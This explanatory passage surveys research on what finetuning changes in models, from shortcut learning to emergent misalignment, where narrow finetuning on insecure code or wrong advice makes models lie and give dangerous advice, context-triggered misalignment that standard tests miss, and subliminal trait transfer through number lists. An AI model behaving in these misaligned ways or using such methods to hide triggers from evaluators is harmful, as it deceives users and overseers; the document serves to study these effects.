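Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A *crosscoder* addresses this by learning one dictionary of features for the activity of both the base and the finetuned model, so that researchers can check which features belong to only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features that the two models don't share. In tests on ten models, each finetuned to show a specific narrow behaviour, it found a feature that controlled the behaviour in all ten. Three earlier versions found such a feature in six, five and four of the models. Earlier negative results may therefore be partly due to weak tools.

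A dictionary entry specific to the finetuned model can still be a combination of directions that the base model had but rarely used, so these methods are better at locating a change than at showing that it is new. The ten models were also built to differ from their base in one narrow way, which makes the difference easier to find than it would be after ordinary finetuning.

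## Which of several consistent rules finetuning adopts

A small finetuning set often fits more than one rule, and the rules can disagree on inputs outside the set. Suppose a diagonal linear network has two inputs that are always equal in the target examples, either both +1 or both −1, and the label is that shared value. Training then gives both inputs the same zᵢ, so the formula βᵢ = hᵢ·sinh(zᵢ) makes their coefficients proportional to their head starts hᵢ. If pretraining gave them coefficients of 1 and 0.1, finetuning ends at about 0.91 and 0.09. On a new example where the first input is +1 and the second is −1, the output is about 0.82, so the network follows the first input, although both inputs fit the target examples equally well.

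Researchers have run similar experiments on real networks. They finetune a model on data that fit two rules, then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers.

### Grammar or surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 such tasks for language models. Each task sorts sentences into two classes and pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, such as the presence of the word "the". This is a simplified version of one task:

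| Sentence | Main verb in the "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | yes | training, class 1 |
| Some cats who are eating mice purr. | no | no | training, class 0 |
| Some cats who eat mice are purring. | yes | no | test |
| The cats who are eating mice purr. | no | yes | test |

Both rules classify the training sentences correctly but give opposite answers on the test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its test answers and those of the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface cue.

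They pretrained RoBERTa models, which learn by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They first finetuned the models on unambiguous data to check that the models could detect each feature. Nearly all of them could, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words failed on two of the four grammatical features.

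On the ambiguous data, however, only RoBERTa-base consistently tended to follow the grammar, and even it often followed the surface cue. The other models mostly followed the surface cue. The models therefore needed far less pretraining to represent a grammatical feature than to prefer it over a surface cue.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences that only the grammatical rule classified correctly. The models pretrained on a billion words needed between 10 and 30 such sentences to switch to the grammatical rule. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. In the two-input network above, a single counterexample would be enough to make the network adopt the correct rule, because it has no other way to fit that example. A large network can presumably fit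 a few exceptions separately and keep the wrong rule for everything else.

The surface cue mattered too. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar.

Later models with little pretraining behaved the same way. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, reused the test in its first round (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), most entries scored below zero, and later rounds dropped the test.

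Training on instructions can also change which rule a model prefers. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. On two tasks with pairs of texts, the base version of GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while an instruction-tuned version tended to use the meaning. On film and product sentiment, both used the meaning, and on a set of online comments, neither had a clear preference.

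### How easily a feature can be extracted

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) examines whether one can predict the choice of rule before finetuning. The paper measures a feature's *extractability* by the number of bits needed to tell someone who has the model's representations of some sentences which of them have the feature. An easily extracted feature takes few bits, because a classifier can learn it from a few sentences and then predict most of the remaining labels.

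The first test of the idea used a small network without pretraining. It classified sequences of ten numbers, and the misleading cue was the presence of the number 2. When the true rule was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences were enough for the network to make no errors on sequences with only the misleading cue. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept using the wrong cue even with many counterexamples. That rule took about 400,000 bits, compared with about 400 for the cue.

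The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the true rule concerned the word "ever", which is acceptable in "No student who was wrong ever resigned" but not in "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". The misleading cue was the presence of any negative word. All the acceptable sentences contained one, but so does the second example, which makes it a counterexample to the cue. Lovering and colleagues began with 2,000 sentences and replaced from 0% to 50% of them with counterexamples. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the finetuned model followed the true rule almost perfectly.

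The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the true feature was the easier one, the models used it even without counterexamples.

Extractability thus has a role similar to the head start in the diagonal network, although no one has derived a formula that connects the two. The correlations also don't prove that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. Lovering and colleagues suggest testing this by training the model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then checking whether the finetuned model uses that feature more.

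The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text if a prompt had a certain feature and negative text otherwise. As this true feature became harder to extract, the share of counterexamples needed for a high reward on prompts with only a misleading cue rose from 1% to 5% and then 50%. Many of these models still did badly on prompts with only the true feature, so they may not have learned the right rule.

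Weakening a cue in the finetuning data doesn't always stop a model from relying on it. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted the data so that single words predicted the labels less well. On two of three datasets, finetuned models still showed strong evidence of relying on such words. On the third, only networks trained from scratch showed this. Reliance on a cue therefore doesn't always come from pretraining, and pretraining can even reduce it.

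### Inherited bias in image models

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much finetuning data it takes to remove a bias that comes from pretraining. They pretrained one image network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then finetuned each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the *false-positive rate*, the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it.

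The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the controls for 4 of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased for the other seven. The inherited bias mattered more when gender predicted the attribute well in the finetuning data and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. More finetuning data removed the difference between the pretrained networks, after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. In sparse regression, by contrast, the false features can remain no matter how much noisy target data is used.

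Changing the mix of finetuning images narrowed the gap in false-positive rates without requiring thousands more images. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the finetuning set, the best pretrained network had a gap of 46 points. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without lowering accuracy, which stayed at 0.88 on a measure of how well the network ranked people with eye bags above people without them (1 is perfect). At 40%, the gap was 5 points and accuracy fell to 0.85. Reweighting the existing images, which requires no new data, also narrowed the gap, but by less.

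A few finetuning images could also make up for limited geographic diversity in the pretraining data. Wang and Russakovsky finetuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to recognise objects in a collection of images of household objects from homes around the world. With 128 finetuning images, 10% of them from that collection, it reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more geographically diverse photographs. Raising the share to 20%, about 13 more images from the collection, increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

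All these experiments used one architecture and trained every layer. Salman and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining biases persisted even when the target data didn't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky attribute this to frozen layers.

### Narrow finetuning with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. This is called *emergent misalignment*. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak because, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, the model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

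The 6,000 examples fit at least two rules. One is to write insecure code when someone asks for Python, and the other is to act against the user in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help separate them. The first paired the same requests with secure answers. The second kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the effect depended on whether a well-meaning assistant could have written the code in that context.

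Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison on four model families. Another model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned with human interests:

| Model | Before finetuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
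| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Finetuning on insecure code lowered the score in every model family. Finetuning on secure code also lowered it in the two Qwen models, so part of their drop comes from finetuning itself.

Finetuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) caused it by finetuning GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice did not cause it. Wrong advice affected a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as much. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model broadly misaligned, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that broad misalignment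 is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Susceptibility varies widely between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. Models that misbehaved at similar overall rates often did so in different ways, although the study ran each combination of model and dataset only once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect and its reversal are robust, using models that switch back and forth between good and bad financial advice.

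### Why the narrow data have broad effects

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared how active the features were before and after finetuning. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the finetuned models reduced misalignment.

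In their account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and finetuning strengthens the ones that make the wrong answers more likely. Pretraining saves samples through the same mechanism. Strengthening one existing feature helps to fit thousands of examples at once with little change to the rest of the model, but it also affects answers to questions that the examples don't cover.

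In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared persona features in four open-weight models with a million web documents from a pretraining corpus. The documents that matched the features best often told stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. These matches don't show that the documents created the features. Testing that would require pretraining a model without such stories.

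Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average finetuning prompt in the base model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the finetuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before finetuning. These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer, so distance predicts individual answers less well.

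Li and colleagues also rewrote the content in a different format, for example turning bad medical advice into code. This cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers was similar in models finetuned on medical and financial advice (cosine 0.77), but unrelated in models finetuned on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). When they instructed a model in its prompt to act evil, instead of finetuning it, distance was no longer predictive. They conclude that finetuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character.

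Both accounts explain the spread of misalignment by structure that was in the base model before finetuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before finetuning could predict alignment scores after it. The two accounts differ on whether one general feature is responsible or the effect spreads locally from the data. A character feature that is more active on prompts like the training data would produce both patterns, but the low similarity between the code and advice directions counts against a single feature shared by all datasets.

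Costa and Vicente propose that finetuning also damages the model's ability to play different characters. They asked models to answer a moral values questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before finetuning, 73% after finetuning on insecure code, and 48% after finetuning on secure code. Answers to repeated questions also became less stable, by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from finetuning in general, and only the rest can help explain misalignment.

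### Rules that apply only in some contexts

A model can also fit mixed data by learning a behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. Similarly, models finetuned on ordinary chats with 20% insecure code mixed in behaved well in standard tests. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

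One of the original controls had the same problem. GPT-4.1 models finetuned on insecure code written for teaching passed the standard test, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question included a similar teaching excuse. For GPT-4o the rate was 0.3%.

These results qualify the finding that misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after finetuning on Betley's dataset and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar number of examples of correct health advice. So few examples could be enough if they only have to weaken features that the earlier finetuning strengthened. But after finetuning on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, Dubiński and colleagues found ten times as many misaligned answers with the Python prompt as without it. The rate with the prompt was only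 0.41%, but a standard test would have missed it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to cats and finetuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before finetuning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

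Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the finetuning inputs changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by η·JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this change with the teacher's own is

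Δ · (η·JᵀJΔ) = η·‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs on the finetuning inputs at all, whatever those inputs are about. If Δ came from a small gradient step towards some trait, the student's step also moves it towards that trait.

For example, suppose the teacher and student are linear models with two weights, both starting at (0, 0), and the teacher's second weight then rises to 0.5. The output for the input (0, 1) represents the trait and depends only on that weight. The student is trained only on the input (2, 1), for which the teacher's output is 0.5. Gradient descent adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the student's weights, which end at (0.2, 0.1), so its output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.1 without any training on that input. If the student had started at (1, 0), its output for (2, 1) would have been 2. Training would have lowered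 that output to 0.5 and moved the weights to (0.4, −0.3), so the output for (0, 1) would have fallen from 0 to −0.3, further from the teacher's 0.5.

The student's second weight changes because the student's output on the input (2, 1) depends on both weights. In the kernel description of finetuning, overlaps of this kind, inherited from pretraining, let a network generalise from a few examples. They also determine what else those examples change.

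*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, near the shared starting weights, and that a teacher whose weights move too far can transmit less of its trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that in longer training on handwritten digits, the alignment between the two gradients persists and contributes to the transfer. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, and an inner product just above zero might have no noticeable effect.

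Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that much of the effect in language models passes through one direction in the model's internal activity. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to this activity to change the model's behaviour. The instruction to love an animal acted on the teacher much like such a vector, and finetuning gave the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector directly to the original model had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Vectors from one model predicted little about a different model's outputs, which fits the need for the teacher and student to share a starting point.

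The signal is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys it. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank adaptation, not when they trained all the weights, and only with an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, not with plain gradient descent. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes the broader claim that low-rank adaptation causes the effect. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its finetuning service trains them, so we can't tell whether those results depended on low-rank adaptation.
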